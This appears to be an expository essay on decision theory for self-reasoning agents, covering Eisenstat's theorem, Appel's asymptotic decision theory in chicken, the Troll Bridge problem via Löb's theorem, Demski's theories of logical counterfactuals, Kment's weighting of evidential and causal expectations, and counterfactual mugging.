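Learners that plan ahead need to know whether they can rely on their own later choices. Eisenstat's theorem is about logical inductors that plan ahead. Demski quotes Alex Appel, who raised the cosmic-ray objection under the name Diffractor, to explain the theorem's main assumption, which the matching-pennies agent failed to meet. Under this assumption, if the agent's best action has an expected utility of 0.7, the agent must also expect 0.7 before it knows which action that will be, even if someone has tampered with a limited number of its past actions.

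A short calculation shows why equality of the two expectations is enough to satisfy the assumption. Before choosing, the agent's expected utility is the average of its evidential expectations, weighted by how likely it is to take each action:

E(U) = Σ P(a) × edt(a)

If edt(a) equals cdt(a) for every action the agent might take, the expected value of selecting an action is the average of those actions' counterfactual expectations, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. If one action has a clearly higher counterfactual expectation than the rest, the agent can predict that it will choose that action, so the average is almost exactly that action's value. If the agent can't predict its choice, the actions it might take must have nearly equal values, and the average is close to all of them. In both cases, selecting an action is worth about the same as the action selected.

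But the assumption can also hold when the expectations differ. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take either of two actions, and each has a counterfactual expectation of 5, but their evidential expectations are 4 and 6. Those also average 5, so the agent values the choice as a whole correctly, although it is wrong by 1 about what it will receive from each action. Demski finds it odd for the errors to cancel this way but has no strong argument against it. His principle that forecasts should not be systematically correctable would rule this out if the agent kept taking both actions, but Eisenstat's theorem doesn't require that principle.

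Eisenstat's theorem also doesn't prove that the agent would leave its own decision procedure unchanged. An agent that doesn't envy another agent's actions may still envy what the other would have done in different circumstances, if its payoff depends on that. Demski mentions a preliminary result by Appel that uses a very similar assumption and covers agents that can modify themselves.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains an extreme example of such a payoff. After each action, the environment simulates the agent with the same history, except that every past reward is zero. The agent receives 1 if the simulation takes the same action and −1 if it doesn't. The environment therefore rewards the agent for ignoring rewards. An agent that worked this out from its rewards would face a puzzle, because the simulated agent has seen only zeros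 and could not have worked it out the same way.

In Appel's 2018 post *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, a learner can test its own models by checking whether the two expectations agree. An agent using asymptotic decision theory (ADT) considers several models of how its actions lead to payoffs, favours the one that offers the highest payoff, and rejects any that fail an accuracy check. Appel found that this check isn't enough in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

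Suppose the agent plays Chicken against a copy of itself. Going straight pays 10 if the other driver swerves and 0 if they crash, and swerving pays 6 if both swerve and 2 if only the agent does. On an accurate model, the copy does whatever the agent does, so the agent should swerve and get 6. On a deluded model, the copy goes straight with its usual probability s, whatever the agent does now. Going straight then seems worth 10(1 − s), which is more than 6 if s is below 0.4.

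The agent therefore uses the deluded model more and more often, until it goes straight in 40% of rounds. The copy does the same, so they crash in all of those rounds, and the agent averages 3.6 instead of 6. The deluded model passes the accuracy check because it correctly predicts how often the copy goes straight overall, even though it is wrong about what happens in the rounds when the agent acts on it.

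Appel's remedy is to reject a model unless the following quantity shrinks to zero over time:

(probability of using the model) × (payoff it promises − payoff the agent expects given that it uses the model)

In the example, this is 0.4 × (6 − 0) = 2.4, so the deluded model fails the test. The same kind of product, an action's probability times its gap, determined how much a bookmaker could charge for the sure-loss bet. Multiplying by the probability also keeps the agent from rejecting a model because of an unreliable estimate for an action it almost never takes, so the test places no real limit on a model's predictions about such actions.

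With this test added, Appel proved that the agent's average regret, compared with always taking the best action on the true model, shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the agent has a fixed, finite list of models, that it gets good enough feedback about its payoffs, and that a true model on the list passes both tests. It therefore assumes that some true model has no lasting gap for the options the agent keeps using. Appel thinks this assumption is plausible for the standard toy games. When a physical model of such a game fails the test, there seems to be an equally accurate model that passes, in which the agent's choice influences its opponent. This influence is the arrow from the act to the prediction, so a causalist can object to it for the same reasons as before.

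Appel could not extend the proof to an agent that keeps adding new models to its list. The biggest obstacle is that a true model may take a very long time to pass the accuracy check. If the agent tightens the check too quickly, it may throw out the true model along with the false ones.

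## If the two must agree, is evidential decision theory correct?

Appel's learner treats agreement between the two expectations as a sign that a model is sound. Someone who thinks the expectations must agree may want to go further and say that an agent should simply follow the evidential rule. That step runs together three claims:

1. For every action the agent might take, cdt(a) equals edt(a).
2. The agent should work out what would happen if it did a by adding "I do a" to its knowledge and seeing what follows. It then computes its counterfactual values from its conditional ones.
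3. Evidential decision theory is the correct rule for choosing.

The first claim doesn't imply the second, although the second implies the first wherever edt(a) has a value. A shop's till receipts and stock count should agree on how much it sold that day, but the shopkeeper doesn't calculate one from the other. If she did, she would learn nothing from their agreement. The first claim doesn't establish the third either. If the two expectations are equal, the causal and evidential rules lead to the same choices, but both may be evaluating the wrong thing.

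### Christiano's argument

Christiano (2018), in *EDT vs CDT*, defends the evidential rule with what Demski calls a "simple argument". Immediately after doing a, an agent that knows only that it did a will expect edt(a), and likewise edt(b) after doing b. An agent that picks the action with the lower evidential expectation can therefore foresee that it will end up expecting less than if it had picked the other.

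Demski describes his sure-loss argument as a formal version of this one. But the sure-loss argument supports only the first claim, because the agent can avoid the sure loss by changing either expectation. To reach the third claim, Christiano's argument needs the further premise that an agent should base its choice on the expectation it will have after acting. Causalists reject this premise because the later expectation includes news about things the agent didn't affect.

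Schwarz makes a similar academic argument in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Suppose the utility of any statement is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. Then an act's evidential expectation is its utility. A causalist can accept that this measures how welcome the news of the act would be, but deny that it measures how good a choice the act is. Another advantage of the evidential rule, according to Schwarz, is that it needs only probabilistic independence, which has an exact definition, while philosophers have long disputed what causal independence is. This would be a reason to accept the second claim if conditional probabilities were always a sensible guide to what an action would lead to.

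The two may not agree. In a second post, *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018), Christiano says he had left out one important argument for the causal rule, which concerns conditioning on impossible events. The Troll Bridge example is an argument against the second claim based on a difficulty of this kind.

### The bridge and the troll

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its result to Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and crossing is worth −10 if the troll blows up the bridge.

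The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can express statements about the agent's own program and about what PA proves. The agent gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes. It also follows the chicken rule, which means that it crosses if it gives crossing probability 0 and stays if it gives staying probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher evidential expectation and stays if there is a tie.

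The dumb reason is crossing under the chicken rule. If the agent gives zero probability only to what it has disproved, it can cross for this reason only if it has proved that it won't cross, so its logic must be inconsistent. The agent can't entirely rule this out, because a consistent system like PA can't prove its own consistency. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives this from a statement G that is true exactly if the system can't prove G. The system can prove that if it is consistent, it can't prove G. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove that it can't prove G, and therefore prove G itself, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

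Still, the agent should be able to weigh the risk. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that its crossing would come from the chicken rule, crossing has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so it should cross.

### Löb's theorem

Anyone who trusts a proof system accepts that if the system proves a statement P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove this implication for a given P only if it can also prove P. So to prove P in PA, it is enough to prove in PA that if P is provable there, then P is true.

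The reason is a self-referring statement L, which is equivalent to "if PA proves L, then P". Assume that PA proves "if PA proves P, then P".

1. Suppose PA proves L. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that it proves L. Combining this with L, it proves P.
2. By the assumption, if PA proves P, then P is true. So if PA proves L, then P is true.
3. But this is just L. PA can carry out these steps itself, so it proves L.
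4. By the first step, PA therefore proves P.

### Why the evidential agent stays

Let K be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves K.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent is certain of K, so if it gave crossing any positive probability, edt(cross) would be −10. Staying is worth 0, so the agent would have stayed. It must therefore have given crossing a probability of zero and crossed under the chicken rule.
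4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves K, then crossing does lead to −10, which means that K is true.
6. PA can carry out this reasoning, because it uses only the agent's program, the troll's rule and arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, PA proves K.
7. The agent is now certain of K. It has an evidential expectation of −10 for crossing and 0 for staying, so it stays.

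The agent is certain that the explosion would happen if it crossed, so it has not weighed any risk, and it would stay even if the explosion left it only a millionth of a unit worse off. K is true only because the agent never crosses, and it never crosses because it accepts the proof of K.

Step 3 assumes that an agent certain of K must rate crossing at −10. But an agent that chooses by a separate counterfactual expectation can be certain of K and still expect 10 from crossing. In the supposed situation, it then crosses because crossing looks good, so the troll leaves the bridge alone. Step 4 therefore no longer follows, and Löb's theorem cannot be applied.

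### Is the agent's reasoning really mistaken?

In an earlier version of the problem, the agent takes whichever action it can prove to be best, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Demski accepts this agent's decision not to cross, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't be sure the bridge is safe when that depends on the agent's own consistency. But he objects to its reason, that the bridge would certainly explode. In the probabilistic version, he thinks the decision not to cross is also wrong.

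One reader replied that the reasoning sounds sane when stated briefly: crossing would show that the agent's logic is broken, and a broken agent gets blown up, so it had better not cross. Demski answers that a chess player judging a move has to work out where it leads without assuming that anyone who played it must be insane. Otherwise the player may avoid a good move only because it looks insane, and it may look insane only because the player avoids it. He adds that an agent that expects the explosion is treating the consistency of arithmetic as something it controls. The comparison is persuasive, although a chess opponent, unlike the troll, doesn't punish a move for being irrational.

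Demski also compares the case to the smoking problem. The inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it would both make the agent cross and cause the harm. The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a bad sign.

Forced exploration doesn't help if the troll treats a random crossing as another dumb reason. A logical inductor that explores may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time. Demski says, without giving the proof, that it will eventually find the argument above and stop crossing. An ordinary reinforcement learner that doesn't reason about proofs will keep crossing if it starts out expecting crossing to be good and the troll punishes only exploration. Its expectation will also remain correct.

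The case therefore counts only against evidential agents that respect logic. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers an agent that respects logic more loosely and so may never become fully certain of K. Demski finds this unprincipled, because ignoring a proof usually means losing easy money on bets, and the only reason to ignore this one is that it leads to a bad choice. But he doesn't claim that an agent must respect logic to be rational, and in a reply to a reader he doubts he could find a decision problem where an agent would do badly because it didn't respect logic.

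The chicken rule creates a dilemma for agents that reason with proofs. An agent without the rule may reason itself into taking $5 instead of $10, but adding the rule may lead it to reason itself out of crossing the bridge.

### Equal in fact, different under a supposition

Demski keeps the first claim and gives up the second. The two expectations should match in the agent's actual situation, but may differ in a situation it only supposes. For example, an agent's counterfactual expectations might be 10 for crossing and 0 for staying.

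| | Actual situation | Supposing that PA proves K |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential expectation of crossing | 10 | −10 |
| Counterfactual expectation of crossing | 10 | 10 |
| What the agent does | Crosses | Crosses |

The gap is 20 in the right-hand column. But the agent crosses there for a good reason, so the argument from "PA proves K" to K fails, and the agent never proves K this way. Its actual conditional expectation of crossing can therefore stay at 10. A bookmaker could exploit the gap only in a situation that doesn't arise.

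Demski considers a cleverer troll that blows up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. He answers that this troll punishes everyone who doesn't decide as an evidential agent would. Evidential agents don't cross, so nobody could cross safely, and the problem would no longer test good reasoning. This is reasonable, but in defending the original example Demski lets the troll change its rule to suit the agent. If an agent crosses on a tie, for instance, the troll blows up the bridge on ties. The two sides disagree about whether crossing despite a proof of disaster counts as crossing for a dumb reason, and the answer determines whether the cleverer troll is just another adjustment of this kind.

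### Three theories of counterfactuals

The first of the three positions in the 2021 post is permissive. Eisenstat had offered Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory in the broad sense, and Demski at first resisted because he didn't see how anyone could find the correct logical counterfactuals. He came to think that a theory of counterfactuals didn't need to identify them. It could work like the axioms of probability, which determine which sets of beliefs fit together but not how likely rain is. The permissive theory has one main axiom, the consistency condition, and any further axioms must be weak enough to allow two-boxing. It doesn't require the agent to explore or to follow the chicken rule.

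Demski calls the second position inferential and sees it as the idea behind evidential decision theory. It holds that an agent should reason about an action exactly as it reasons about new information. A Bayesian conditions on the action, while an agent that works by proof adds the action to its axioms. This position is the second of the three claims at the start, and it leads to the wrong answer at the bridge because the agent can always infer "disaster" from "crossing leads to disaster" and "I cross".

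The third position restricts the permissive theory by adding constraints strong enough to make an agent's learned counterfactual expectations approach its learned conditional expectations, at least when it gets good feedback. The constraints must not make the two equal at every moment, or force the agent to lower its counterfactual expectation of crossing whenever it finds a proof like that of K.

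| Theory | Relation between the expectations | Newcomb's problem, perfect predictor | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | May differ forever | Allows either choice | Can cross |
| Inferential | Equal by construction | One box | Stays |
| Restricted | Approach each other with good feedback | One box, if it works as intended | Crosses, if it works as intended |

Demski rejects the permissive theory because of the sure-loss argument and because an agent that follows it may never learn to take one box in repeated play. He favours the restricted theory, but in 2021 he had not constructed it, which he said lowered his confidence in the whole approach.

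Refunded bets moved the market's prices to the evidential expectations in the repeated game, but in their ordinary form they don't solve Troll Bridge. A trader can build such a bet from two others, one that the agent crosses and gets 10, and one that the agent stays, which pays back the stake. Once PA proves K, the first of these is worthless, so the price of the combination falls too. Demski would like the refunded bet to be a basic contract with its own price. Traders could then keep that price high despite the proof, as long as crossing never turned out badly.

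He admits this would depart radically from the ratio formula, because the price of a bet could differ from the ratio even when the ratio exists. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, since a bet that is always refunded has no useful price. But when the agent crossed, it might be because crossing looked good, so the troll's proof need not succeed.

The other difficulty is that an agent working alone gets no feedback on what would have happened had it acted differently. Demski suggests that a human supervisor could sometimes correct an AI system's expectations about actions it didn't take, focusing on the expectations that look badly wrong. He notes that people can't comment on every option and are poor at giving numerical rewards.

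### Do bets matter if nobody offers them?

Demski's case against the permissive theory relies heavily on the claim that traders could exploit a gap between the two expectations. Vanessa Kosoy, who thinks good beliefs matter only as a means to good results, asked in reply to his 2021 post why an agent should care that traders could exploit it if its environment never lets anyone make such trades.

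Defenders of sure-loss arguments usually answer that the bookmaker is imaginary and only reveals a conflict in how the agent values things. This doesn't answer Kosoy's objection, because she can still ask how the conflict harms an agent who never meets a bookmaker. Demski accepted that this was a weakness, but defended such arguments because they have led to many principles that look right for other reasons. He said he would welcome a formal link between the arguments and practical success.

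The argument from learning could supply part of that link, because an agent that never tests a better action loses real payoffs. But it doesn't apply to the belief that two-boxing would have paid $11, because no payoff can refute that belief. If Kosoy is right, the case for equality is weakest where causalists most want to deny it. Kosoy's own approach may not require solving Troll Bridge in advance. Demski thinks it plausible that infra-Bayesian learners would handle the problem by discarding any hypothesis that did badly on it, although this wouldn't explain what the correct reasoning is.

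### The causalist who rejects logical counterfactuals

A physical causalist can cross the bridge without any of this machinery. The troll reacts to a fault in the agent's logic, and crossing doesn't cause that fault. The causalist therefore keeps the probability of a fault the same when evaluating crossing, values crossing at close to 10, and crosses.

This causalist will also notice that Demski's complaint about the evidential agent resembles an old complaint about one-boxers. Demski objects when an agent treats the consistency of arithmetic as something it controls. Yet his preferred counterfactuals have an agent treat a predictor's past calculation as depending on its choice, because both follow from the same program, and the program's output is also a matter of logic. The causalist may ask why "my taking one box would make the earlier calculation come out differently" is a good counterfactual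 if "my crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent" is a bad one.

Demski can answer that he doesn't claim to know which logical counterfactuals are objectively correct, only that an agent should keep the ones its experience supports. In repeated play of Newcomb's problem, each choice pays what the logical hypothesis predicts. An agent that crosses the bridge for a good reason finds it safe every time. But the payoffs in Newcomb's problem fit the physical hypothesis too. The causalist can therefore accept everything an agent learns from experience and still reject the extra constraints of the restricted theory, which were chosen partly to exclude physical counterfactuals.

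### Kment's average of the two

Another option is to keep both expectations rather than replace one with the other. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the philosopher Boris Kment argues that an agent should weight them by its beliefs about whether the past and the laws of nature determine its action.

He thinks Newcomb's problem supports the causal rule, but a case from Ahmed supports the evidential one. In Ahmed's case, an agent is certain that the past and the laws determine everything. It can raise its arm or keep it down, and either act is a bet on whether yesterday's state of the world and the laws made it inevitable that the arm would stay down.

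| | Arm bound to stay down | Arm not bound to stay down |
|---|---|---|
| Raise it | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

If the agent raises its arm, the arm wasn't bound to stay down, so it loses $1. If it keeps its arm down, it wins $1. The evidential expectations are −1 for raising and 1 for keeping it down. Let q be the agent's probability that the arm was bound to stay down. The act can't change the past, so cdt(raise) is 11q − 1 and cdt(keep down) is 11q − 10. cdt(raise) is higher by $9 whatever q is, although the agent knows that anyone who raises their arm loses. Kment agrees with Ahmed that the agent should keep its arm down.

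On Kment's explanation, an agent should hold fixed the facts its decision doesn't causally affect and evaluate each action on the assumption that the action is compatible with those facts. If the agent is sure that such facts determine its action, only a past that leads to raising is compatible with raising, so the value of each action is its evidential expectation. If the agent is sure that they don't, every past it considers possible is compatible with either action, so the value of each action is its causal expectation. If the agent is unsure, the value is a weighted average of the two.

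In the small Newcomb problem, suppose an undecided agent gives a probability of 0.1 to being determined to take one box, 0.1 to being determined to take both, and 0.8 to not being determined. When it evaluates one-boxing, it leaves out the case in which it is determined to take both, so the remaining 0.1 and 0.8 become weights of 1/9 and 8/9. One-boxing is then worth 1/9 × 10 + 8/9 × 5, or about 5.56. Two-boxing is likewise worth 1/9 × 1 + 8/9 × 6, or about 5.44, so the agent takes one box. If the probabilities of being determined to take one box and to take both were 0.05 each, the weights would be 1/19 and 18/19, and the agent would take both.

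On this theory, a gap between the two expectations can be permanent without being a mistake. Demski's bookmaker could still exploit the agent, which values one-boxing at 5.56 while choosing and at 10 given that it takes one box. The theory also makes the choice of boxes depend on beliefs about determinism, even when the payoffs and the predictor's record stay the same. Kment accepts that these beliefs should matter and that he must restrict the dominance principle behind two-boxing. He doesn't claim to have solved the other problem cases for causal decision theory, such as Egan's.

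Causalists need not accept that determinism calls for a new theory. In her reply to Elga's related dilemma, Fusco treats the laws of nature as a kind of predictor. A two-boxer could extend that comparison to Ahmed's bet and say that raising the arm is like taking both boxes, because it is the better act whatever the past was like, even though those who do it end up poorer. This reply is consistent, but a sure loss of $1 is harder to accept than the loss in Newcomb's problem, because the link between the past and the act is certain rather than dependent on a predictor's skill.

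### Equal expectations and the wrong policy

Even if the two expectations agreed everywhere, they might both lead to choices that the agent would have wanted to rule out in advance. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $1. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed tails.

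Paying now costs $1 and brings nothing back, while refusing costs nothing, so the evidential and physical counterfactual expectations are both −1 for paying and 0 for refusing. Both rules therefore recommend refusing, and there is no difference between the expectations for a bookmaker to exploit or an experiment to remove. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 and a policy of refusing is worth 0, so an agent that could have committed itself then would have committed to paying.

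Changing from physical to logical counterfactuals doesn't help by itself. The agent's decision procedure may well determine what the predictor would have done after heads, but the agent knows that the coin landed tails, so it gives no weight to that branch. To recommend paying, a theory has to be what decision theorists call updateless, meaning that it evaluates the whole policy from the standpoint the agent had before it saw the coin. Many people find this advice hard to accept, since the agent hands over money for the sake of a result the agent knows didn't happen.

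More experience may not settle this either. If the game is repeated many times, an agent that records the tails rounds separately will find that refusing always beats paying by $1 in those rounds, while an agent that compares whole policies will find that payers average $4.50 a round. Both sets of records are accurate, and the two expectations need not differ in either.

Demski says that none of his three theories deals with problems of this kind. He divides the open questions in decision theory into three groups. A theory of counterfactuals should handle the first group, which includes Newcomb's problem, the five-and-ten problem, Death in Damascus and Troll Bridge. The second group would require an updateless theory and includes counterfactual mugging, XOR blackmail and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The third concerns several agents reasoning about one another, as in the prisoner's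 dilemma and chicken. He has doubts about applying updateless reasoning to logical uncertainty and fears it may worsen the multi-agent problems, but he still considers it the best hope for the second group.
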